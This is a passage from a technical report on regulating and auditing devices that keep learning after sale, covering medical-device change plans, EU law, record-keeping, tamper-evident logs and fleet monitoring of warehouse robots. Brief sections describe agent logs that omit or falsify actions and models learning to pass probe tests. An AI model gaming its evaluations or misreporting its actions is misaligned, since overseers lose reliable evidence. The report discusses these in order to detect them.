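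Bio-creep can also happen from one product to the next. Makers bring many devices to the American market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change control plan, the maker must compare the new device with the version the FDA originally authorised, without any changes made under the plan. This only partly protects against bio-creep, because once the FDA clears a modified version in a later submission, makers can compare new devices with that version.

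### Whether any approved device learns by itself

Public sources identify no authorised medical device that automatically retrains a machine-learning model at each site. *AEGIS* (2026), a proposal for supervising medical AI after sale, reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with machine learning by June 2026 and that makers generally lock them after approval.

Few makers use change control plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes research by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who found plans for only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 72% of these plans reported all four elements the researchers looked for. Dabek and colleagues call the low use a possible missed opportunity and suspect there are barriers that nobody has identified yet. Some makers may also have planned no significant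 changes.

Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a lung disease from images, is a real example of a central update under a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the maker retrained the locked model and tested it on data from patients who were not in the training set, using both of the comparisons described above. The new version had to meet the original device's targets for overall accuracy, and the maker compared it with the previous version to check that it was not worse for particular groups of patients.

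In 2023 the FDA cleared a product with a simpler form of automatic local adaptation, the iLet insulin pump. It starts from the wearer's body weight and then adjusts its own dosing to that person, so each pump has a different learned state. But a fixed rule adjusts a small number of dosing settings, and the maker could test the whole rule in a clinical trial. A neural network that updates a million parameters is much harder to test this way.

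### Locked or adaptive devices

A locked device gives doctors and investigators one known version, but its accuracy can still decline. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) lists changes in patients, clinical practice and measurement conditions among the causes. Regulators may not notice because, according to *AEGIS*, makers do not have to report gradual decline to the FDA's adverse event database.

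*Algorithms on regulatory lockdown in medicine* (Boris Babic, Sara Gerke, Theodoros Evgeniou and Glenn Cohen, 2019) argued that regulators should focus on continuous monitoring and put less effort into plans for future changes. Monitoring can detect a problem that nobody predicted, in a locked device as well as an adaptive one. But it detects the problem only after some patients have used the faulty version, and a small hospital may not have enough cases to reveal a decline quickly. A plan that requires a test before each update can keep some faulty versions from reaching patients. The two approaches work best together, and the FDA's guidance includes monitoring in the plan.

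Freyer and colleagues, one of whom works for the device maker Philips, welcome change control plans but doubt that the plans can accommodate devices designed to keep learning. A maker can plan only for changes it anticipates, and a plan's usefulness depends on what the regulator will accept. The restriction to anticipated changes is partly deliberate, since a regulator cannot judge the risks of a change that nobody can describe. A maker could reduce the conflict by describing and testing the update rule instead of each result, as with the insulin pump. The regulator would then need convincing evidence about the states the rule can produce, and simulations can provide only part of that evidence.

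European makers have had even less freedom to change approved devices. A significant change to a medical device can require a new assessment, and Freyer and colleagues say that the cost often leads makers to sell static models. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed adding change control plans to EU medical device law. The proposal also includes regulatory sandboxes, in which a maker and a regulator could test an adaptive device together for a limited time. The proposal was still going through the legislative process in late August 2026.

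Other countries are adopting similar plans. *Emerging Trends in National Artificial Intelligence Governance for Health* names the United Kingdom and Canada alongside the United States, and describes a comparable programme that Singapore introduced in December 2024. Regulators from several countries agreed on principles in IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). These allow automatic and local changes, and suggest that makers describe how they will install, check and document each local version and work with the hospital. The principles are not binding, and some countries do not accept such plans.

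### Machinery in the European Union

The warehouse robots would fall under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which applies from 20 January 2027. It has special requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic", but its list of definitions does not include that phrase.

Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, interprets it as covering most machine learning, including models that stop learning before sale, because their behaviour evolved during training. This reading would bring Intertek more customers. It also fits poorly with the risk assessment rules, which require the manufacturer to consider hazards from the machine's intended evolution that are foreseeable when it goes on sale. That wording suggests the evolution happens after sale. A robot that retrains itself every night is covered on either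 reading.

The Regulation restricts what such a robot may learn. Its control system must not let it act outside its defined task and movement space. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions during the risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. It must also be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. A fixed limiter and a working rollback would help the company meet these requirements. But a robot that learned to take a shortcut through a walkway outside its permitted area would violate the Regulation even if it never touched anyone.

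Most of the robot's learning may not need an outside assessment. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, third-party assessment is compulsory for self-evolving safety components that use machine learning to perform safety functions. If the nightly update can change the detector that slows the robot near people, the company needs an outside assessor. If the update can change only the grip, the company may be able to assess the product itself. The company must still treat gripping as a possible hazard, because EU rules also require that nothing a machine holds should fall, and a dropped sack of rice can injure someone.

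Nightly learning would not normally count as a "substantial modification", the legal term for a change serious enough to bring new obligations. The term covers only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that create a new hazard or increase a risk, and that require certain new protective measures. The manufacturer plans the nightly updates, so it has to assess and deal with their risks before sale. The simulated robots of the previous section could supply evidence for that assessment. If a customer replaced the update rule with its own, that could count as a substantial modification, because the manufacturer had not planned for it.

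### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places its strictest requirements on high-risk systems, which include many medical products and systems used in decisions about people. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes are exempt if the provider defined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. This exemption resembles an American change control plan. The Act does not specify how detailed the description of the changes must be, so it is unclear whether "the adapter may change every night within these test limits" would be enough.

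Article 15 of the Act as adopted in 2024 also requires providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale to reduce the risk of feedback, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. This kind of feedback led the warehouse robots to give up a good grip after two unlucky attempts.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements, mainly because the supporting standards were late. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as certain biometric systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

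Under the same amendment, most of these requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incident reporting, among other things. The warehouse company therefore has to meet the general machinery rules first and the AI-specific rules about a year and a half later.

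A transitional rule in the amendment shows how closely the law links approval to a shared design. If a maker has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the new requirements apply, it can keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting them until the design changes significantly. The European Union does not say whether learning by individual units can count as such a change. The reference to type and model suggests that a new update rule could count, while one robot's nightly adapter probably would not. A maker that relies on this reading should get legal advice, because the units in its fleet may come to differ greatly.

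### Records that the law requires

The legal duties to keep records were mostly written for software that changes in distinct versions:

| Law | What to record | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Interventions, and versions of safety software uploaded after sale | Five years after each upload |
| EU Machinery Regulation, for self-evolving machines | Data on the safety decisions of software-based safety systems | One year after collection |
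| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Events that the system logs automatically | At least six months |
| US device rules cited in the FDA's 2024 guidance | Quality records, including approved changes | The expected life of the device, and at least two years after its release for sale |

In February 2026, the US replaced most of the rules in the last row with an international standard that the FDA describes as substantially similar. The guidance also recommends that labels describe the current version at each site, including local modifications. A maker with hundreds of local versions would have to generate that information automatically.

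The five-year duty may not cover the warehouse robots' adapters, because they are not uploaded safety software. However, the European Union also requires a machine to collect evidence of any modification to its installed software or configuration, and a changed weight arguably counts as one. The company would be wise to log every nightly update, as the next section describes, without waiting for a court or regulator to settle the point.

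### Liability for what a product learns

Approval does not protect a manufacturer from claims by people its product injures. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It requires a court deciding whether a product is defective to consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. The Directive's introduction states that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

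A manufacturer can often defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. It cannot use this defence if the defect comes from software, including updates, that it still controls. Suppose a robot learns to force boxes into full shelves and one falls on a worker. If the manufacturer supplies and maintains the update rule, it will struggle to argue that the robot was safe when it left the factory. Courts have not yet decided how much control a manufacturer has over learning that takes place entirely on a customer's site.

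The Directive also gives manufacturers a reason to keep records for longer than the machinery rules require. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to do so. Injured people can generally bring claims for up to ten years after the product went on sale. A manufacturer that deleted its safety data after one year could be unable to explain an accident in year six. Storing every nightly adapter for the whole fleet of warehouse robots would take about 1.5 terabytes a year, so there would be little need to delete them to save disk space.

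## Recording what each unit has learned

Saved adapters alone would not explain an accident. Suppose robot 1417 pushes a box into a full shelf at 14:05 on 9 March, and the box falls on a worker. An investigator who arrives the next day has to find out which learned state controlled the robot, what it sensed and did, how it acquired the habit, and whether other robots have it too. The record should be designed to answer those questions:

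| What to record | What the investigator can find out |
|---|---|
| Release identifier | Which tested version the robot started from |
| Hash (a short fingerprint) of the learned state, with the time it took effect | Which state was in control at 14:05 |
| Snapshots | How that state behaves in a new test |
| Update log | Which nights and which data produced the habit |
| Inputs, decisions and motor commands around safety events | What the robot sensed, chose and did |
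| Human changes | Whether someone replaced a part, edited a note, changed a limit, restored a snapshot or marked careless picks as successes |

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks evidence from AI systems by how fast it decays. Processor memory is lost first, followed by the input the model was working on. Logs and stored memories last longer, and weights are among the most stable. But if a robot retrains itself every night, the weights that caused an accident in the afternoon may be gone by morning. The robot should therefore save a snapshot and suspend its updates as soon as a safety event occurs.

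### Recorders for the moments before an accident

Aircraft and cars already carry devices that record data from just before a crash. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), a flight recorder typically holds 17–25 hours of data and a car's recorder as little as 30 seconds. Both overwrite their oldest data. In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed a similar device for robots, called the ethical black box. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) said researchers still had to work out what it should record, how often, over what period, and how to protect people's privacy.

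*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) answers some of these questions in a draft open standard. The recorder collects sensor readings, motor commands and the robot's decisions, with the reasons for them if possible. It sends nothing back, so it cannot affect the robot. Each operating record includes the time on both the recorder's clock and the robot's, because the two may differ.

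The draft would need additions for a robot that learns. The robot's version number is optional, and none of the listed fields holds the learned state, although a maker could put a hash of that state in the field reserved for the maker's own use. Each record also has a simple checksum, which detects accidental damage but not deliberate changes.

In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) tested the idea by staging an accident in a mock warehouse. Volunteers acted out a scuffle between two workers, one of them wearing a powered exoskeleton, and later a box fell on the wearer. Two volunteer investigators, who did not know the story, interviewed the witnesses and read the log, which held 12 values per second. When the box fell, every value dropped to zero, which showed that the exoskeleton had lost power. The log showed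 no arm movement by the exoskeleton during the scuffle, but an unplanned fault had stopped it recording the muscle sensors, so the investigators could not rule out that the wearer had pushed his colleague. This was a single trial, and a power cut is much easier to see in a log than a harmful learned behaviour.

Regulators have found that short recordings can miss the cause of a crash. According to *Event Data Recorders* (2026), a rule from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, the original standard for cars required five seconds of data before a crash, at two samples per second. Research showed that five seconds was often too short to capture the important manoeuvres at junctions or when a car left the road. The new standard requires 20 seconds at ten samples per second, or 200 samples of each quantity instead of 10. Manufacturers must phase it in from September 2028, and most must comply fully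 by September 2031. They had objected that recorders would need more memory, and more backup power to save the data if the crash cut off the electricity. A robot's recorder also needs backup power in case an accident damages the battery.

Recordings of this kind cannot show how a robot learned something. If robot 1417 began forcing boxes into shelves in January, the cause occurred two months before the accident.

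### The update log

The update log covers those months. It has to include more than the training data, since the order of the data, the random choices and even the rounding can change the result. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, designed such a log for language models. For every small batch of examples, it records:

- the identifiers of the examples, in order;
- the random seed, a number from which the computer can regenerate its random choices;
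- the learning rate, which controls the size of the training step;
- the number of the update to which the batch contributes.

The software versions, the type of processor and its settings go into a separate file. With all this information, Abdullah X could repeat training runs of models with up to 2.8 billion weights and get exactly the same weights and optimiser memory. Each repeat used a single graphics processor and the same software as the original run.

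Such a log is small. In one of these runs, it took about 384 bytes per batch of eight examples. If each warehouse robot trains on 300 such batches a night, the fleet's logs take about 84 GB a year. The training data take far more space. If each robot learns from 1,000 picks a day and keeps 500 KB of images of each pick, it stores 500 MB a day, and the fleet stores 365 TB a year. The log can therefore refer to data kept on the robot, where the last 30 days take up 15 GB.

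The log should also include the results of each acceptance test, rejected updates and the physical circumstances. Drawing on his experience as a hardware manager at a robotics company, Jayaraj (2026) writes in *Robotics will not have a clean Llama moment* that logs are useful only when a team can match them to what happened at the site. He recommends recording the state of the controller, how the robot recovered and the physical cause of the failure. Without a record of the physical cause, an investigator might see that a robot changed its grip after 20 failed picks but not that its gripper was loose.

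### How much space snapshots take

A log helps an investigator trace causes, but a snapshot lets them test the state directly. One adapter takes 2 MB, so saving a snapshot of all 2,000 robots every night takes 2 MB × 2,000 × 365 = 1.46 TB a year. If the robots changed their whole 6 GB model, the snapshots would take 4,380 TB a year.

| Method | Adapter, per year | Whole model, per year |
|---|---|---|
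| Full snapshot every night | 1.5 TB | 4.4 PB |
| The same, with what is needed to resume training exactly | 8.8 TB | 26 PB |
| Stored differences between nights | 0.4–1.2 TB | 1.2–3.5 PB |
| Snapshots only at triggers, for 1% of robots a night | 15 GB | 44 TB |

The second row is larger because training usually uses more precise numbers than the finished model does. A common method stores each weight and two running averages of its past updates as 4-byte numbers, which takes 12 bytes per weight instead of 2. The company can avoid the extra storage by starting each night's training from the saved 2-byte weights with empty averages, though this may make learning less efficient.

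Storing only the differences between copies saves space when few weights change. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of stored values stayed the same after one step of reinforcement learning. In the 2-byte format they used, a weight has to change by roughly 1/256 of its size before the stored value changes, and most steps are smaller than that. They could replace a 14 GB copy with a 140 MB list of changes without losing any information.

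A night of training has hundreds of steps, so the saving would be smaller. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) reports that in models with 7–8 billion weights, 26–79% of stored values were the same at the end of training as at the start. The third row of the table uses this range and adds one bit per weight to mark which values changed. The saving may be even smaller for small adapters, because a small weight needs only a small step to change its stored value. For whole models, the saving may grow as the weights change less. *Lossless Compression for LLM Tensor Incremental Snapshots* (2025) examined over 28 TiB of saved models and found large changes early in training and steadier values later.

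Differences are also more fragile than full copies. To rebuild the state from night 300, the company needs every difference since the last full snapshot. *NeMo-DCR* (2026) points out that a single error persists into all later versions. Saving a full snapshot every 30 nights limits the damage, and checking each rebuilt state against the hash from that night reveals the error.

Taking snapshots only at triggers, such as a collision, a failed acceptance test or a repair, uses the least space. But slow drift does not trigger a snapshot, and one taken after an accident does not show when the behaviour that led to it began. Each robot can reduce this problem by keeping its last 30 nightly states and uploading them all when a trigger occurs. That needs 60 MB on the robot for adapters, or 180 GB for whole models. The warehouse company has little reason to save space on adapters and should keep every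 nightly snapshot of them.

### What a hash shows

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, 32 bytes long in the widely used SHA-256. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different string. If the hash of a stored snapshot matches the one that robot 1417 recorded at 14:05, the two files are almost certainly identical.

Different hashes show that two states differ, but not whether the difference matters. After the first night, almost every robot will have its own hash, and a rounding difference in one weight changes the hash as completely as a new habit of forcing boxes does. To find out whether a difference matters, the company has to compare the robots' behaviour. Even robots with the same hash may behave differently, because they may have different cameras or processors.

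The hash must cover everything that affects what the robot does. The in-cell method of Liu and colleagues stores the update in a separate file, so a hash of the release alone could match every night while the model's answers changed. The warehouse company should therefore hash the adapter, text notes, thresholds and any optimiser memory along with the release. It also needs a fixed file format, because the same values in a different order give a different hash.

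### Protecting the log from later changes

Someone who can edit a log entry can usually replace its hash too. A chained log makes this harder by storing the previous entry's hash in each new entry. If someone alters Tuesday's entry, its hash no longer matches the copy in Wednesday's. A person with full control of the log could still alter Tuesday's entry and recompute all the later hashes. *aiAuthZ* (2026) notes that only a copy of a hash kept outside the system can expose such a complete rewrite.

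Each night the company can combine the robots' latest hashes in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until one 32-byte hash remains. This structure is a Merkle tree. If the company sends the final hash to an outside auditor every night, the auditor has to store less than 12 kilobytes a year. To prove later that robot 1417's entry was part of the tree, the company needs only 11 other hashes, or 352 bytes.

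Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built a recorder of this kind for software agents, described in *Agent Flight Recorder*. It added 512 bytes and about 48 microseconds per event, and it detected all the edits, deletions and reorderings in their tests. They publish the combined hashes on a blockchain, a public record that no single party controls, but they consider this worthwhile only when disputing parties have not agreed on someone neutral to hold them. For internal audits, they say, a chained log on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough.

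The protection begins only when a hash leaves the company's control. If a hash is sent out once a night, someone who breaks into the system could change up to a day's entries undetected. Bindschaedler and colleagues also state that their recorder does not guarantee a complete record, because it cannot protect an event that never reaches it.

### Why a second record is necessary

A chained log can pass every check and still be false. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) modified the software that runs a coding agent so that it wrote false logs. In 14 runs the software left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs because the software had computed it over the false entries.

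Logs can also be incomplete unintentionally. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, and found that its log omitted actions requested by the model in 19 of 28 runs. They found the gaps by comparing this log with a second one kept outside the agent's software. In a test, this comparison detected 64 of 66 log alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The best AI reader did much worse with only the agent's log. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a log that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

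For a warehouse robot, the fixed limiter or the warehouse's own computer could serve as the second writer. The limiter can count how often it reduces a grip force, and the computer has a record of which orders the robot completed. If the limiter recorded 41 interventions in a day and the robot's log contains 39, two entries are missing from the log.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Yue Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains why such a record matters more for some claims than for others. Suppose the company says that in March every robot used only adapters that had passed the acceptance test. One reliable record of a robot using an untested adapter disproves this. To support the claim, an auditor needs evidence that no such use went unrecorded, which the company's own log cannot provide, even with valid signatures. The paper recommends agreeing in advance on the exact claim, the period, the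 records, who writes them and what would count as a violation. If a necessary record is missing, the auditor should call the claim undecidable and name the record. Logging standards may eventually help, but in September 2026 the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, was at the final-draft stage and a European one was awaiting approval.

### Signed reports from the robot

Software on a robot could record the hash of an approved adapter while running a different one. Remote attestation makes this harder. The company sends the robot a new random number. A protected part of the robot's processor hashes the installed software, including the adapter, and signs the hash and the random number with a secret key that other software cannot read. The company checks the signature, compares the hash with a list of approved ones, and uses the random number to confirm that the report is new.

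*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) says the strength of the signed report depends on the protected hardware, an up-to-date list of approved hashes and trust in the hardware maker. The report shows only what is installed, but *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) describes an extension, proof of execution, in which the report also shows that a particular program ran and produced a particular output.

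A frozen fleet needs only one hash on the approved list for the life of the release. The warehouse fleet produces 2,000 new hashes every night that nobody can know in advance. The company could instead approve the process, by having each robot sign a statement that the approved update rule produced tonight's adapter from last night's adapter and a specified set of data. This statement would show where the new adapter came from, but not that it is safe. *PAL*M* (2026) describes related work on signed evidence about a model's training data and training process.

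Other systems solve related problems. *AttestLLM* (2025) checks for a hidden watermark in a language model's weights to ensure that a device runs only an authorised model, but this would not identify what the model has learned since. *Atlas* (2025) records a model's history through its development and leaves updates from many separate devices to future work. Robot 1417's investigator would want a dated, verifiable link between an observed action and the exact model version, settings and stored information behind it, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun list as a missing tool.

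### Privacy and the need for training data

Makers often choose on-device learning so that customers' data never leave the site, but an investigator needs those data to repeat the robot's training. Camera images from a warehouse may show workers' faces, customers' addresses or confidential products. Contracts may also forbid the maker to collect such data. Jayaraj names customers' data rights as one reason robot makers cannot pool their fault records as easily as makers of self-driving cars can.

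**Sealed local storage** keeps the data encrypted on the robot, and the customer holds the key. The maker sees only hashes, which later show whether the data have changed. But a fire could destroy the evidence along with the robot, the robot eventually overwrites old data, and the maker cannot search the whole fleet for a pattern.

**Release on incident** lets the customer unlock only what the investigation needs. Bindschaedler and colleagues give every event its own key, so an auditor examining three events out of a thousand can receive three keys and read nothing else. This depends on choosing the right events. If the habit of forcing boxes began in January, images from March won't explain it. A customer who might share the blame also has a reason to release as little as possible, though the chained log at least shows the auditor that the other entries exist.

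**Summaries** contain numbers such as the day's failed picks, average grip force and damaged goods. They reveal less about people and are often enough to show when a robot's behaviour changed. They cannot be used to repeat the training, or to answer questions that nobody thought of when choosing the numbers.

Uploading only snapshots does not completely avoid the problem, because models can memorise some of their training data, so the company should encrypt stored adapters and restrict access to them. The warehouse fleet could reasonably send adapters, logs and summaries to the company every night and keep the images sealed on each robot for 30 days. A safety event would stop the robot from overwriting the images.

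### Requests to delete data

A worker or customer may ask the company to delete images that a robot has already learned from. Deleting them need not break the chained log. *aiAuthZ* stores the content of each entry separately in encrypted form, then erases the content but keeps the hash, so the chain remains valid. The log still proves that the entry existed, but nobody can read its content. The identifiers in an update log may also be personal, so Abdullah X suggests replacing them with coded ones.

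Removing the images' influence from the adapter is harder. Abdullah X returns to a snapshot from before the model first used the images and repeats the training from there without them. On average, this repeats about half of the training if the images appear at one random point, and about 95% if they appear at 20 random points. The rerun also needs all the other training data used since that snapshot, and a robot that keeps images for 30 days may no longer have it.

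Deletion can also weaken an investigation. Training without the images produces a different adapter from the one that caused the accident, so investigators need a saved snapshot to see how the robot behaved that day. That snapshot may contain traces of the deleted data. The company needs a rule, agreed with its customers and lawyers, for deletion requests that arrive during an investigation.

Scheduled resets make most deletion requests easier. Images from before a robot's last reset no longer influence its adapter, so the company does not have to repeat any training. The company still has to delete old snapshots and text notes based on those images, and check whether it used the images to train a newer release.

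## Monitoring and testing the fleet in service

Good records help investigators after an accident, but to prevent one, the company has to notice that robot 1417 has started forcing boxes into full shelves while the other 1,999 robots work normally.

### Why a fleet average is not enough

Suppose every robot damages 1.5% of its goods in February. In March, 1,980 robots improve to 1%, but the other 20 get much worse and damage 20%. The fleet average is

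(1,980 × 1% + 20 × 20%) / 2,000 = 1.19%,

so a manager who looks only at the average sees an improvement. The median and the 95th percentile are both 1%, so they look healthy too. A chart of all 2,000 rates, or a list of the worst, would show the 20 bad robots immediately.

Google found a similar spread on real phones. *Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization* (Wang, Mathews and colleagues, 2019) compared several ways of adapting a keyboard's next-word model to each user, using reports from more than 300,000 phones. The best setting raised average accuracy from 16.6% to 19.0%, and 47% of users gained at least two percentage points. Of two other settings, one had a higher average gain (1.8 points against 1.5), but the other gave more users a gain of at least two points (39% against 29%) and had more users at both extremes. When the model learned fast from small batches, adaptation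 made it less accurate for a large share of users.

A robot without a fault can still get the worst score by chance. If every robot has a 1% chance of failing each test scene and faces 300 of them, a typical robot fails three, but about two of the 2,000 will fail ten or more. The company should retest the worst robots on fresh scenes before it repairs them. It should also list severe events separately, because a robot that drops one sack beside a worker is more dangerous than one that dents forty cartons.

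### Probe sets with learning paused

The most direct check is to run the same probe set on every robot with learning turned off. The warehouse robots can do this while they charge, after the nightly update and before they start using the new adapter.

A robot that fails a share f of such scenes passes 300 independent ones in a row with probability (1 − f)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when f is about 1%. A robot with no failures in 300 scenes therefore has a failure rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. At 1,000 picks a day, that limit still allows nearly ten failures a day, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 scenes without a failure. The scenes also have to be independent, because 300 photographs of one shelf provide little more evidence than one photograph.

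The limit found for robot 1417 doesn't apply to robot 1418, which has a different adapter. If the company gives one scene to each of 300 robots and sees no failures, it can conclude only that the fleet's average failure rate is probably below 1%. Nineteen of the 2,000 robots could fail every scene without raising the average above 1%.

A probe set stops working if the robots learn from it. This can happen even if the training step is switched off during the test, because a robot that saves the test scenes with the day's pictures will train on them the next night. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative article warns that a model may then learn to pass evaluations rather than to be safe. The company can avoid this by testing a temporary copy, as in the simulations before release, and can use the hash to confirm that the original has not changed.

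Leaks can also be indirect, such as when engineers keep adjusting the update rule until the robots pass. Comparing scores on old and new scenes can reveal this. If the release scores 95% on both sets, but the robots average 98% on the old scenes and 95% on the new ones, the old scenes have probably influenced the robots' training or selection.

A probe set also misses any fault its scenes do not trigger. Robot 1417 would pass every night if no scene contained a full shelf. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a related problem, which is that a monitor calibrated on the release may raise alarms about inputs the system has since learned to handle, and miss new kinds of failure. The company could keep 200 scenes unchanged, so that results stay comparable from month to month, and replace the other 100 every month with scenes from recent accidents and near misses. It also needs an easy way for warehouse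 workers to report odd behaviour, much as doctors report unexpected side effects of drugs.

Old skills need test scenes too. According to the Alan Turing Institute's *Continual Learning Stability Testing*, the tester has to keep data for every task the system has learned and repeat the whole set of tests after each update. Testing less often saves money but can miss temporary forgetting. In research that the Institute cites, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) tested models at every training step and found that they often became much worse at old tasks when a new one began, then recovered. Tests at the end of each task had missed this. A robot that needs several nights to learn a new product might be unsafe with an old one for part of the week.

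### A frozen release beside the learner

The company can also run the release on the robot's live camera images and log where its choices differ from those of the learned version. Switching off the adapter restores the release, so the comparison needs extra computing but almost no extra storage. If each robot does this for 5% of its 1,000 daily picks, the fleet makes 100,000 comparisons a day.

Because these comparisons come from real work, they can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test. Suppose robot 1417 increasingly pushes boxes in scenes where the release would stop and call for help. An engineer could notice the change weeks before a box falls and add those scenes to the probe set.

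A difference is not necessarily a fault, since the robots learn precisely so that they can do better than the release. The log also can't show whether the release's choice would have worked, because the robot carried out only the learned one. To find out, the company could let the release control a random 1% of picks. That gives only about ten picks a day on each robot, so judging one robot takes weeks, but it gives 20,000 a day across the fleet. The choice has to be random, or one version might get the easier goods. The two failure rates together suggest a cause:

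| Release | Learned version | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Rising | The robots have learned something harmful |
| Rising | Rising | The goods, lighting or hardware have changed |
| Rising | Steady | Learning is compensating for such a change |

In the last case, a scheduled reset would make the robots worse.

### Detecting changed inputs

An input detector looks for unfamiliar data, so it doesn't need correct answers to compare against. *Nazar* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete system of this kind for phones. Each phone flags images on which the model's confidence is low and sends the flags to a central log, along with details such as location and weather. A program then looks for conditions that many flagged images share.

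An earlier account of the system, *Monitoring and Adapting ML Models on Mobile Devices* (2023), explains the method with five log entries from New York and Helsinki. The phones flagged both entries from snowy weather and one of the three from clear weather, so a flag was three times as likely in snow. New York also looked like a possible cause, because two of its three entries were flagged. But one of those two came from a snowy day, and once the program attributes that flag to snow, only one of the city's three entries has a flag left to explain. That is too few to count New York as a cause, so the program reports only snow.

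The trials used photographs with artificial rain, snow and fog based on historical weather records. The detector alone was mediocre, with an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of 0.73 out of 1 over 16 kinds of image damage. Combining flags from many phones worked much better, and the program grouped the images perfectly in seven of eight weather scenarios. On driving photographs, adapting a separate model to each cause gave 10–19% higher accuracy than continually adapting one model to everything. The process took 49.5 minutes on average, including 46 seconds to find the cause.

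A wrong diagnosis would cause many errors. A model adapted to fog classified 66.7% of foggy images correctly but only 26.8% of clear ones. The program can also flag only the conditions recorded in its log. If one manufacturer's lenses blur the image and the log does not name the manufacturer, the program may flag a phone model or a city instead. The warehouse company should therefore log the site, gripper age, camera type, firmware, lamps and packaging supplier.

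After adaptation, the detector flagged damaged images no more often than clean ones. Adaptation may have fixed the problem, but the method also trains the model to be more confident, so a robot that had become confidently wrong would stop raising alarms. Running the detector on the frozen release avoids this. The company still has to test behaviour, because no input detector will flag a robot that has learned the wrong behaviour from ordinary goods.

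### Testing whether two models answer alike

Many language models choose their words partly at random, so two different answers do not prove that two models differ. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for this problem. The tester collects several answers to the same prompts from each model and counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. The gap between the models is

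similarity within the first model's answers + similarity within the second's − 2 × similarity between the two.

If answers match at 30% of positions within each group but at only 24% between groups, the gap is 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.24 = 0.12. To judge whether this gap is large, the tester can mix all the answers, then repeatedly split them at random into two groups and recalculate the gap. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a gap of 0.12 or more, the tester concludes that the models differ.

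With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models that the researchers had compressed or watermarked. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the training data were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of the published weights.

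Some services also return the log probability of each possible next token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper test based on these values. The test sends the single letter "x", requests one token in reply, and compares the average log probabilities from two periods. Hourly checks of one model would cost about $0.14 a year, against $146 for the test of Gao and colleagues, and the cheaper test was better at detecting small changes. The researchers monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. None of the providers they contacted confirmed a particular change.

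The operator of the warehouse fleet can already tell from the hash that an adapter has changed. These tests are more useful to a customer or outside auditor who can question a unit but not inspect its files. Even for them, a yes-or-no result has little value when the unit learns, because with enough answers the test will almost always find a difference from the released version. The size of the difference is more informative, and an auditor can track it from month to month.

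A small gap does not prove that a unit is safe. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test to unofficial resellers of language models, cautions that a pass covers only the samples tested. Chauvin and colleagues had trouble detecting small adapter updates with any method, probably because such updates change the model so little. In one model, 256 steps of adapter training moved the weights about 250 times less than 256 steps of ordinary training. Their method also does not show what has changed.

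### Finding the unusual robots

An operator can compare the units with one another as well as with the release. Pérez-Corral, Mestre and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Atypical Clients in Federated Learning via Representation-Level Divergence*, did this for ten simulated devices that trained a shared model. They gave every device the same 128 probe images and recorded which artificial neurons each image activated. If two images activate similar neurons in the shared model but very different ones in a device's model, that device has learned to group images differently. Adding up such differences gives each device a score D, which the researchers convert to

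z = (D − median of all scores) / (median distance from that median).

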